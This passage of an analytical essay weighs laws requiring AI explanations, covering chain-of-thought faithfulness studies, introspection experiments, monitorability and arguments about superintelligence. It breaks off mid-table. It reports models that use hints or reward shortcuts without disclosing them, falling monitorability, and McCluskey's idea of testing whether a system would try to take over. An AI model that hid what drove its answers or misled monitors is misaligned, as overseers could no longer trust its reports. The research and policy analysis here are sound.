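### Explanations that satisfy only the rule

Lee predicts that companies would find ways to comply without informing anyone. For example, if the law requires "algorithmic transparency", a bank could offer each customer it refuses a file of several gigabytes that records every arithmetic operation behind the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has since ruled this out by requiring an explanation that an ordinary person can follow.

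The second way is harder to stop. If a law with real penalties requires a convincing explanation, Lee expects companies to train an AI to supply one. The AI would receive the facts of a case and the decision, and write a justification of no more than a dozen steps. A second AI would try to tell these justifications from human ones, and the competition would make the justifications steadily more persuasive. Lee thinks such a law would backfire, because people would find it much harder to get a decision overturned. A bank today would not need this training, since an ordinary language model can write a polite and plausible refusal letter from the applicant's file.

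The remedy is to require explanations that are specific enough to be proved false. "Your application did not meet our overall risk profile" is too vague to check. If the bank instead says what change to the application would have led to approval, a regulator can make that change and rerun the model. The regulator could do this for a random sample of refusals each year and fine the bank for every false statement, which would make it risky for banks to invent reasons.

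### McCluskey's proposal

Peter McCluskey, who was looking for an alternative to pausing AI development, would apply such tests to the most capable systems. He has little sympathy for the usual reason for explanation laws, and suspects that many people who want loan decisions explained are looking for someone to blame for their own poor choices. But he thinks a well-written and well-enforced requirement would modestly increase transparency and make an AI less likely to deceive people about something important.

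He also expects the requirement to slow some kinds of AI more than others. A developer whose system uses recognisably human concepts should be able to find them and show how they affect its answers. If the system uses inhuman concepts, the same task would take far more work. McCluskey believes such systems are also harder to align with the goals people intend. The law would therefore discourage developers from building the systems he considers most dangerous.

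McCluskey admits that he at first dismissed the idea as unfeasible, but then decided that his standard had been too perfectionist. He would experiment to find out what makes an AI's answer change, rather than ask the AI how it reached that answer. Other, more specialised AIs that people had carefully vetted would help.

McCluskey gives the example of a system that classifies a photographed plant as a bush or a tree. Changing one pixel at a time would produce an unreadable list, so he asked GPT-4 for better features to vary. It suggested height, trunk thickness, and the structure of the branches and leaves. McCluskey thought this list was better than his own, which was height and species, but the test only works if there is an automatic way to find the system's estimate of the plant's height. The system's answer may also depend on context, such as whether someone has just asked it about Christmas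 trees. He thinks developers would try to reduce such effects if they had to document them.

McCluskey's other example is the question "do you plan to take over the world?" Rewording the question would reveal little, because the answer may depend on whether the system expects to succeed, on its understanding of morality, or on a judgement that it should say no regardless of the truth. He would like to alter the system's belief about its chances and see whether its answer changes. The dangers he sees are that a developer might falsely claim to have found the belief, and that a system that suddenly believed it could succeed might try to take over, although he would rather this happened during a test than later.

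Researchers have since come closer to such tests. For example, Gurnee and colleagues made a model name rugby instead of soccer. But an estimate of the chance of seizing power would probably be much harder to isolate than a sport.

McCluskey ended with lukewarm support for an explanation requirement. He thought any such law would probably either be so broad that it blocked valuable software or have loopholes that defeated it, and that people would argue endlessly over whether an explanation was adequate. At worst, the requirement could come close to a ban on progress. Strong laws were not politically feasible when he wrote, and he suggested aiming for ones that might pass after some alarming event.

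His hope that the burden would fall on inhuman systems depends on strict enforcement. If officials accepted any fluent text, a developer could attach Lee's explanation writer to even the strangest system at almost no cost, and the burden would fall most heavily on developers who tried to give true answers.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

Another response to opacity is to test whether a system works rather than ask how it works. London (2019) defends this approach for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. His examples, as *Black-box assisted medical decisions* recounts them, are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and lithium, which stabilises the mood of many patients for reasons nobody fully understands. Doctors trust these drugs because trials and long use have shown that they work. London adds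 that the findings of rigorous tests are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. Doctors' rejection of the asthma rule, based on what they knew about patients, partly supports him, but the rule also shows that a model can pass a test on past records and still be dangerous.

A proper trial would have caught the asthma problem, but only after asthmatic patients sent home on the model's advice had done badly. The readable model revealed the problem in advance.

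Trial results also generalize less well for AI than for drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that people often expect a drug's effects in a trial to hold outside it, while an AI model may fail at another hospital in the same city. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" printed on some images, which identified the type of machine rather than anything about the patient's body. Such a network could score well at the hospitals that supplied its training images and fail when a hospital bought new equipment.

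Showing that failures are very rare takes a large number of tests. If a system fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so 300 tests without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even those would cover only conditions like the tested ones. A drug has a fixed formula and a stated use, whereas people can ask a language model almost anything, and some will search for requests that make it fail.

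The analogy with medicine also leaves out fairness. A patient who takes lithium wants to get better, and evidence that it works is most of what she needs. A patient denied a scarce treatment that went to someone else has a complaint about fairness. *“Just” accuracy?* takes London's argument seriously but holds that allocating medical resources fairly requires explainability. A refused borrower is more like the patient who was denied treatment, because an accurate credit model may still have rejected her on grounds she could fairly dispute.

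### Tests, audits, incident reports and liability

Lawmakers who do not put explanation first can choose among several other requirements, each with its own blind spots.

| Requirement | What it can bring to light | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome testing | Frequent errors, and differences in error rates between groups, before release | Rare failures, untested conditions, and errors that the test data count as correct |
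| Independent audits | Problems that the company overlooked or hid | Anything the auditor could not see or did not look for, and later changes to the system |
| Incident reporting | Harms that nobody foresaw | Harms that nobody recognises |
| Liability | Harms serious and traceable enough for someone to sue | Small or scattered losses, and causes that nobody can prove |

Outcome testing is the only one of these that can easily be done routinely before release. Grieman and Early illustrate how it can mislead with an imagined classifier that tells tigers from polar bears by background colour. It could be right 95 per cent of the time and still fail on a tiger in the snow. A tester who suspects this can add pictures of tigers in snow, so an explanation that reveals what the classifier relies on can help people design better tests.

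Auditors can examine real decisions, so they can catch a model that behaves well only on artificial test cases, as Slack and colleagues' loan model did. But they need access, and a company that pays its own auditor has reason to choose a lenient one. Opaque models are also harder to audit. *AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) notes that an organisation with a black-box model may not know whether it complies with the rules on sensitive personal data, let alone be able to prove it in an audit. Zerilli and colleagues would match the scrutiny to the stakes. A parole tool would need both certification and continuing independent reviews of its performance, while certification before purchase might be enough for a system that recommends films.

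Incident reporting suits dangers that nobody can list in advance, which is one reason California and New York require it of frontier developers. It works only if someone recognises the incident. Investigators may be able to trace what happened when a model helps with a cyberattack, but if a model wrongly refuses loans to 2,000 careful borrowers, nobody files a report because each refusal looks like an ordinary business decision.

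Liability leaves the company to decide which precautions are worth their cost. Grieman and Early overstate the case when they argue that whoever bears responsibility, whether the company or a regulator that approves its systems, can meet it only by understanding why the AI makes its decisions. A drug company can test a medicine, warn of its side effects and insure itself without knowing how the medicine works. But they are right that rules based on fault have a weakness, which is that a company usually pays only for harm it could reasonably have foreseen. They cite *Blyth v. Birmingham Water Works*, an English case from 1856 in which a severe frost damaged a fire hydrant that had worked for 25 years, flooding a house. The water company did not have to pay, because such a frost was too remote a possibility. An AI developer could similarly argue that it could not have foreseen a harm because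 its model is opaque. Lawmakers could remove this excuse by making companies pay for certain harms even when they could not have foreseen them, but victims would still have to show that the AI caused the harm.

These four requirements can also miss a mistake that a simple explanation would expose. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its records still list a debt she paid off last year. The model works as intended and passes its tests, an auditor is unlikely to pick out her file, and nobody reports an incident. She could sue if she knew about the mistake, but a lawsuit might cost more than the loan was worth. If the bank tells her the debt was the reason, she can send proof that she paid it.

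## Whether a capable system can explain itself

If a language model helps decide who gets a loan, the bank can prompt the model to explain why it recommended a refusal. It will produce a clear explanation immediately, without anyone having to calculate Shapley values or trace features through a network. If these explanations become accurate as models become more capable, lawmakers have less reason to put explainability first, because developers will solve the problem by improving their products.

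### Altman's comparison with the brain

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made an argument of this kind on 30 May 2024, when Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed him at a summit in Geneva. Altman admitted that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, and Thompson asked whether this was a reason to stop releasing more powerful models. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron, yet Thompson can follow rules and "we can ask you to explain why you think something". The transcript is machine-generated, but Inquirer's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn't understand how AI works* (2024) quotes almost the same words.

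Altman also said that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was very well characterised. That is an argument for outcome testing whether or not a model's explanations are any good, but the comparison with the brain depends on their quality.

People's explanations of themselves are not very reliable either, as the experiment with swapped photographs showed. But a listener can draw on a lot of knowledge to interpret another person's answer, because she has a similar mind, knows the usual motives, and may have watched the speaker for years. Later in the interview, Altman himself gave a reason not to extend this trust to AI when he said it was a mistake to assume that the systems think like humans, and that he tries to see each of them as an "alien intelligence".

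Researchers can also observe a model's internals more easily than a person's brain. David Bau, who studies how neural networks work internally at Northeastern University, points out in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can take five years to examine a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of signals in an artificial network within minutes. We ask people for their reasons partly because we have no better way to find out. With a model, researchers can compare its stated reasons with its computation, although Bau says it is hard to make sense of so much data.

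Altman does not seem to think that asking a model to explain itself can replace examining its internals. He told Thompson that the more people understand about what happens in these models, the better. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and that Altman was particularly interested in one researcher's work there. In *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson*, an interview from April 2026 for The Most Interesting Thing in AI, the two men began with whether people's understanding of AI is keeping pace with its power, then turned to chain of thought.

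### What a model can offer as an explanation

A model can justify an answer afterwards, write out its reasoning beforehand, or report on its internal state.

Suppose the bank's model recommends refusing an applicant and, when asked why, cites her short job history. This justification is faithful if her job history affected the recommendation and the model has left out nothing else that did. A language model writes a justification as it writes any other text, by predicting one word after another, and it can do so without using the calculation behind the recommendation. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave this kind of justification when it said it had added numbers by the schoolbook method.

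A model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the reasoning can help produce the answer. But the model may give the same answer regardless of what it writes. Researchers test for this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 and, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), found that the influence of the written reasoning varied substantially between tasks.

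Even when a model uses the reasoning it writes down, that reasoning may leave out something that influenced it. The bank's model might write three sentences about debt and income and base its recommendation on them, but have weighed the debt more heavily because of the applicant's foreign name. Someone would have to change the name to discover this, because editing the three sentences would not reveal it.

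Reports on internal states are harder to assess. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for counting such a report as introspection:

- It must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a neural network because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but fails this condition.
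- The model must not have worked it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model must have registered the state in some way before describing it. If researchers stimulate a model to say "love", it may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with that word without having noticed anything.

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, says his experiments provide only indirect evidence on the last condition.

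### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Young reports that the cues systematically changed models' answers but that the models' explanations did not mention them. The kinds of models the bank might use now write much longer reasoning, which could give them more chances to mention such influences.

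In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the written reasoning of two models reflected how they reached their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not show that an explanation is complete.

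Young, a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. He counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer. The five kinds of text hint were influential 10,276 times.

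Young then had AI models judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The other first searched for telltale phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
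| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data label gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ most on the professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any mention of it as an acknowledgement, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A model that mentions the opinion but argues for the answer on other grounds could pass the phrase search and fail Sonnet's test. Sonnet's stricter test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, because an applicant wants to know what decided her case.

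DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 75 per cent of cases in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks the rate was higher partly because he worded his hints more explicitly. A bank therefore cannot infer from either figure how often its own model would disclose an influence. But both studies show that models often write plausible reasoning that omits something that changed their answer.

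Both also count only the cases in which the hint worked. A model that mentioned every hint, whether or not the hint affected its answer, would get a perfect score, but its explanations would be useless. Young describes another experiment, by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles.

Customers usually see even less of the reasoning than researchers do. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint, and searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither place in 11.8 per cent. They almost never appeared only in the answer. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, they appeared in the reasoning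 in 93 per cent of cases and in none of the answers.

Young suggests that models systematically suppress what they know. Keyword counts cannot establish that, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. But the gap between a model's reasoning and its final answer matters for explanation laws. If a bank bases its refusal letter on the final answer, the applicant will get the version most likely to leave out what influenced the model.

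### Asking a model about its internal state

Lindsey tested whether models can notice changes that researchers make inside them. To find an internal pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations h at one layer as it was about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words:

v_bread = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

He then added a multiple of this pattern to the model's activations while it answered a different prompt. In that prompt, he told the model that researchers might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identify the thought correctly. Otherwise it could have inferred the thought from noticing that it was writing about bread.

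Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. Anthropic's commercial models did not claim to detect a thought in any of the 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the patterns during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes, so a general bias towards saying yes does not explain its successes.

In one failed trial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The pattern had clearly influenced its words, but its report was still wrong. When he did not mention injections beforehand and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 trials suggested introspection. Lindsey also warns that the model may have invented many of the details in its successful reports, such as how an injected thought felt.

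In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also added the pattern for bread to the model's activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. It seems to have checked its earlier state to decide whether it had meant to say the word. That is a real form of self-knowledge, but here it led the model to claim an intention that Lindsey had planted.

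*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, MIT and elsewhere, found a similar ability in open models. Google's Gemma3-27B detected 10.8 per cent of injected thoughts at one strength and both detected and named 4.6 per cent, with no false alarms. The ability came from the later stages of training. Before those stages, the model claimed to detect an injected thought about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not one was present.

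Later training also seems to make models deny too much. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind the model's refusals, detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. Adding one small trained adjustment to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms, even for concepts not used to train the adjustment. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that nothing is there, because it may reflect a trained habit of denial.

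These experiments make it harder to dismiss all self-reports as invention. But they involve a single strong, artificial pattern, whereas a loan decision depends on many weaker influences at once. Detecting that "debt" was present would not show how much it had affected the decision.

### Why capability need not bring faithfulness

Developers reward models for correct answers and for replies that people like. They can give both rewards without checking whether a model's explanation matches its computation. A model that adds correctly and then describes the method taught in school can receive both, even if it added in some other way.

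Rewarding a model for its answers can even encourage it to use a shortcut without mentioning it. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint, the models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding models for results also made their reasoning somewhat more faithful in general, but the improvement soon levelled off.

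People's approval is no better a guide to whether an explanation is accurate, because a model can earn approval by being convincing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The study did not test models' explanations of their own decisions, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment, one-sided arguments only slightly increased acceptance of wrong answers. Still, a loan officer who finds a model's explanations more convincing every year cannot conclude from this that they are becoming more accurate.

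OpenAI tries to protect its models' reasoning by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders used in training, because models rewarded for reasoning that looks good would learn to make it look good. Frontier Voices, an unsigned online compilation, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called this approach "somewhat fragile" in October 2025. It adds that ChatGPT shows users summaries of its reasoning for the same reason, since users' reactions to the full text would also act as grading. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a model's relevant behaviour or aims from its reasoning and actions. OpenAI reported in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that monitorability had fallen in that model.

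One model's decline does not show that capability causes the problem. Baker and colleagues have argued that reasoning can be useful to an observer without being completely faithful. Someone watching for sabotage needs the reasoning to mention the sabotage, and it matters less if the model leaves out why it chose one word over another. But GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's flagship, and its decline is the opposite of what one would expect if models became more open as they became more capable.

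Some evidence points the other way. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints, but size is a poor measure of ability. When the models are ranked by their accuracy on questions without hints, the six most accurate acknowledged influential hints 78 per cent of the time on average, and the six least accurate 60 per cent, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4. The gap is even larger under Young's other method.

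Twelve models are too few to show that greater ability was the cause, because they also differed in how their developers trained them. QwQ-32B answered more questions correctly than the same-sized OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, but acknowledged hints only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for OLMo. Similarly, in Lindsey's tests of introspection, the two most capable models did best, but capability did not strongly predict performance among the others. Models may well become more open as they improve, but how developers train them seems to matter at least as much.

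### Training models to explain themselves accurately

If ordinary training does not reward faithful explanations, developers could reward them directly. But nobody can write the correct explanations in advance, because a word that changes one model's answer may have no effect on another's, and its effect on the same model may change during training.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, solved this by experimenting on the model as they trained it. In one example, they ask the model why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. Suppose it answers that he wanted to be helpful. They then add a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and ask again. If the model now answers that he wanted to take the credit, the added word has changed its answer, and a faithful explanation should mention that word.

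Let I be 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let M be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise. The model receives a reward of 1 when I = M and 0 otherwise. The researchers measure faithfulness over a set of questions as the correlation between I and M. A model scores zero if it mentions every inserted word or none of them, so the measure avoids the weakness in counting only the hints that worked.

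Cheah and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Their scores rose from near zero to as high as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training and 0.691 on other kinds. If half of the inserted words changed the answer and mistakes were equally common in both directions, a score of 0.664 would mean that the explanation was wrong about whether the word changed the answer roughly one time in six. The improvement is large, but that error rate is still high for letters to refused borrowers.

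The training carried over poorly to other influences. A model trained to disclose neutral inserted words did not reliably disclose phrases that revealed the user's opinion. Llama showed some transfer in this direction but none in the reverse, and Qwen showed none in either. A bank cannot list everything that might sway its model, so it needs the model to disclose even influences that nobody trained it to disclose.

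In a separate test, Cheah and colleagues trained models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The correlation between these answers and the truth rose above 0.66. But when they asked the same models to explain their decisions, the models still struggled to mention the words they had correctly identified as influential. An auditor might therefore learn more from a model trained this way by asking whether the applicant's name affected the result than by asking it to explain the result.

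*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used interpretability tools to find out what the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B respond to, and how its output changes when someone alters its activations or removes part of its input. The researchers then trained several models, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, to predict these results.

| Model that described the features of Llama 3.1 8B | Score out of 100 |
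|---|---|
| The same model, without training | 40 |
| No model; the description of the most similar known feature | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger relative, trained | 64 or 74 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model of similar size, trained | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B itself, trained | 76 |

The larger model's score depended on how well the researchers translated the small model's internal patterns into the larger model's own. General ability evidently did not make up for unfamiliar internals. This partly supports Altman's idea, since a model may be better able than others to describe itself. But two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B scored 77, so similar internals may be enough for one model to describe another.

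The training made more difference than either size or self-knowledge. It also passed on the limits of the tools that supplied the answers. If a tool mislabels a feature, the model learns to repeat the wrong label fluently.

### Checking what the model says

The best reply to all this is that the bank can check a model's stated reason instead of trusting it, by rerunning the application as it would to check a counterfactual. If the stated reason is a short job history, but the model still refuses the applicant when the bank enters a longer one, something else was enough to cause the refusal.

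A self-explanation could therefore be useful even if it is often wrong, because it suggests what to test. An application may contain hundreds of details, and trying every combination would take too long. McCluskey wanted to find out what changes an AI's answer by experiment rather than by asking it, but researchers can do both. Those with access to the weights can also test a stated reason with the internal methods described earlier.

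Other models can do much of the reading. Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 10,276 of Young's cases for $48.99, or about half a cent each, so a regulator could afford to have every refusal checked. But when Young's companion study compared three automated methods on these cases, their overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On the hints about the professor, some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A developer could therefore choose the most favourable checker, just as a bank could choose the most convenient attribution tool.

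A false reason is also much easier to catch than a missing one. Young knew which hint to look for because he had planted it. Nobody plants the influences in a real loan application, so if the applicant's choice of words swayed the model, an examiner will discover this only if she thinks to change them. Another model that reads only the text can't detect an influence that neither the reasoning nor the answer mentions. Lindsey adds that models with more awareness of their own states might become better at deception, which would make such omissions harder to find.

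A law could allow banks to use a model's self-explanations only if they test them first. A US lender would take a risk by copying an untested explanation into a refusal letter, because a fluent guess may not contain the principal reasons that US law requires. If the bank reran the model before sending the letter, it could drop any stated reason that made no difference to the decision. The rule would also give developers a commercial reason to train for accurate explanations, since banks would prefer models whose explanations usually passed the test.

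## Whether explanation loses its point when systems exceed human intelligence

A bank can test its model's stated reasons only if somebody understands them, and future systems may decide on grounds that no person can follow. Some opponents of explanation duties therefore think that such duties suit only a short period, before machines overtake people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems will become more intelligent than people.
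2. People will then be unable to understand a correct account of a system's decisions, or will have no need of one because its results will be better than theirs.
3. An explanation that people cannot understand or do not need has no value.
4. Lawmakers should not put first a duty that will lose its value.

The second step forecasts both that people will lose the ability to understand a system's reasons and that they will stop needing them. These forecasts need different evidence. If people could no longer understand the reasons but still needed them, explanation would remain relevant. They would be living with decisions whose results they could not judge, and would badly want an explanation they could not get.

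### Yampolskiy's impossibility claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions made by superintelligent systems cannot be given an explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He also argues that no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation of such decisions. He exempts simple programs in restricted domains, such as one that plays tic-tac-toe.

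His example is a network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. A list of all the facts and the network's weights would be useless to the applicant. If the lender names only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different.

Yampolskiy uses a result about data compression to argue that no cleverer method could solve this. An explanation has to be shorter than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision, so he compares it to a compressed file from which a computer can restore the original exactly. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so at least one string of each length has no shorter version. Most strings can hardly be shortened, and fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more.

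The mathematics is correct but has little bearing on mortgages. Most of the strings it counts have no pattern, whereas a network can predict repayment only because its data contain patterns. The applicant also doesn't need an explanation detailed enough to rebuild the model. The principal reasons for a decision can be true even if they leave out dozens of small contributions.

Yampolskiy's standard also rules out explanations of much weaker decision-makers. His mortgage network is not superintelligent, and he says that people are also black boxes and often make up reasons after they have decided. If nobody can give a complete and comprehensible explanation of a loan officer's decision either, then something other than superhuman intelligence makes such explanations impossible.

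Yampolskiy's claim about human understanding depends more directly on intelligence. Universities demand higher test scores for harder subjects. Because a five-year-old could not follow an account of DNA, parents tell her that a baby grows from a seed and an egg. Yampolskiy expects the gap between a superintelligent system and an adult to be at least as wide as the gap between an adult and a child. He suggests that nobody could grasp an idea that required an IQ above 250, since no one has ever scored that high, and that the real limit may be much lower.

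But the child has learned something true. Similarly, a patient whose surgeon says that an artery is blocked can still ask sensible questions about the operation. To prove that explanation will become worthless, Yampolskiy would have to show that simplified accounts of superhuman decisions will mislead people, not just that they will be incomplete. Sometimes they will mislead, as the asthma rule would have misled a hospital that acted on it, even though it summed up the pneumonia data accurately.

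Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs. Gödel showed that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable, so Yampolskiy concludes that some decisions must be unexplainable. He concedes that translating decisions into conjectures might not preserve their meaning. If it doesn't, Gödel's result gives no reason to think that a decision such as a bank's refusal of a loan is unexplainable.

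### Models that outgrow their explanations

Sarkar (2022) raises a similar worry about model size in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* People can take in only so much information, so explanations cannot grow along with models and have to leave out more as models get larger.

People cannot get to know the training data either. Sarkar estimates that the language model GPT-3 learned from about 245 billion words, which would take a thousand people nearly four years to read at eight hours a day. Companies may also withhold or destroy the data. He compares explaining a model without its data to explaining the course of a river by the motion of its water while ignoring the valley.

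Sarkar concludes that explanation is probably in a race against complexity that it may never win, but he finds this less troubling than it sounds. People explain themselves well enough without understanding their own brains. An employee who says she is late because her bus was cancelled has given a good explanation, because her boss only wanted to know what was different that morning. Physicists likewise describe the flow of water with equations that ignore its individual molecules.

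The comparison with water is a good reason to doubt that a system's size determines whether it can be explained. A bathtub holds hundreds of times as many molecules as a glass, but it is no harder to explain why it empties when someone pulls the plug. A large network may also have regularities that can be described without following each weight. Researchers have found some, such as the two parallel calculations Claude 3.5 Haiku used for addition, but they have also found many outputs they could not trace. Knowing the number of weights is not enough to predict whether they could trace a loan decision.

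Sarkar adds that explanations require labour and computing power, and that people rarely want them in everyday uses such as film recommendations. He expects customers to choose a cheaper or better-performing model over a more explainable one. This supports limiting explanation duties to important decisions, as current laws mostly do. It also supports having a law for those decisions, because the applicant who wants an explanation doesn't choose the bank's model.

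### Emergent order and irreducible computation

Dean Ball's argument in Hyperdimensional starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's description of markets as orders that arise from human action without anyone designing them. Ball sees evolution, brains and neural networks in the same way. Training keeps whatever weights work, whether or not people can understand them.

Ball then turns to computational irreducibility, an idea of the scientist Stephen Wolfram. Some calculations have shortcuts. For example, the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n without adding them one by one. An irreducible calculation has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to carry out the steps. In a passage Ball quotes, Wolfram argues that people could trace every step of such a system and still have no "global human-level explanation" of why it works. Ball infers that,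 if Wolfram is right, there is a trade-off between a network's interpretability and its power.

Wolfram presents this as likely, not proven, and the trade-off does not appear everywhere. Caruana and colleagues' readable model matched the opaque ones at predicting which patients would return to hospital. Even an irreducible calculation can have partial explanations that are short, exact and useful, as one of Wolfram's favourite examples shows.

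Rule 30 is a program that colours rows of cells black or white. Each new cell's colour depends on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new cell is black when either of the other two cells is black, and white otherwise. If the left neighbour is black, these colours are swapped. The resulting pattern looks random, and nobody has found a quicker way to predict a cell far down the page than working through the rows above it.

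Yet people can say a good deal about why a particular cell ten rows down is black. Influence spreads by one cell per row, so the cell can depend on only 21 cells in the starting row, the one directly above and ten on either side. Changing the starting cell ten places to the left always reverses the result. Anyone can test the other 20 by changing each in turn and running the program again. A loan applicant needs similar information about which facts could have affected her result and which change would have reversed it.

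Irreducibility is a bigger obstacle to prediction than to explanation. When a bank explains a refusal, the model has already done the calculation, and the bank can run it again with altered data. An engineer who wants to know what a system will do in every situation it might meet cannot run every calculation in advance.

Ball accepts much of this. He thinks networks may turn out to be "interpretable enough" for regulators, auditors and lawyers, and he expects engineers to make them fairly predictable. His argument is therefore compatible with a duty to tell a borrower the main reasons for a decision.

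### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess programs have played better than any human for decades, so chess offers a direct test of whether people can understand a system that surpasses them. The evidence on whether such programs use human concepts is mixed. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers, the researchers could detect human ideas, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent that guessing would score if half the positions contained the idea.

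*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports a more encouraging result. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games in its training data, yet researchers could accurately recover many human chess concepts from its network.

AlphaZero may also know things that people do not. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find some of them and teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones, and looked for a list of numbers v such that

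v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations in the preferred and the worse continuation, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. They favoured lists with few non-zero entries, so that each would represent a single idea behind AlphaZero's plan.

The researchers then tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, using example positions. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts because they could not reconstruct them more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games.

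Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final experiment. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
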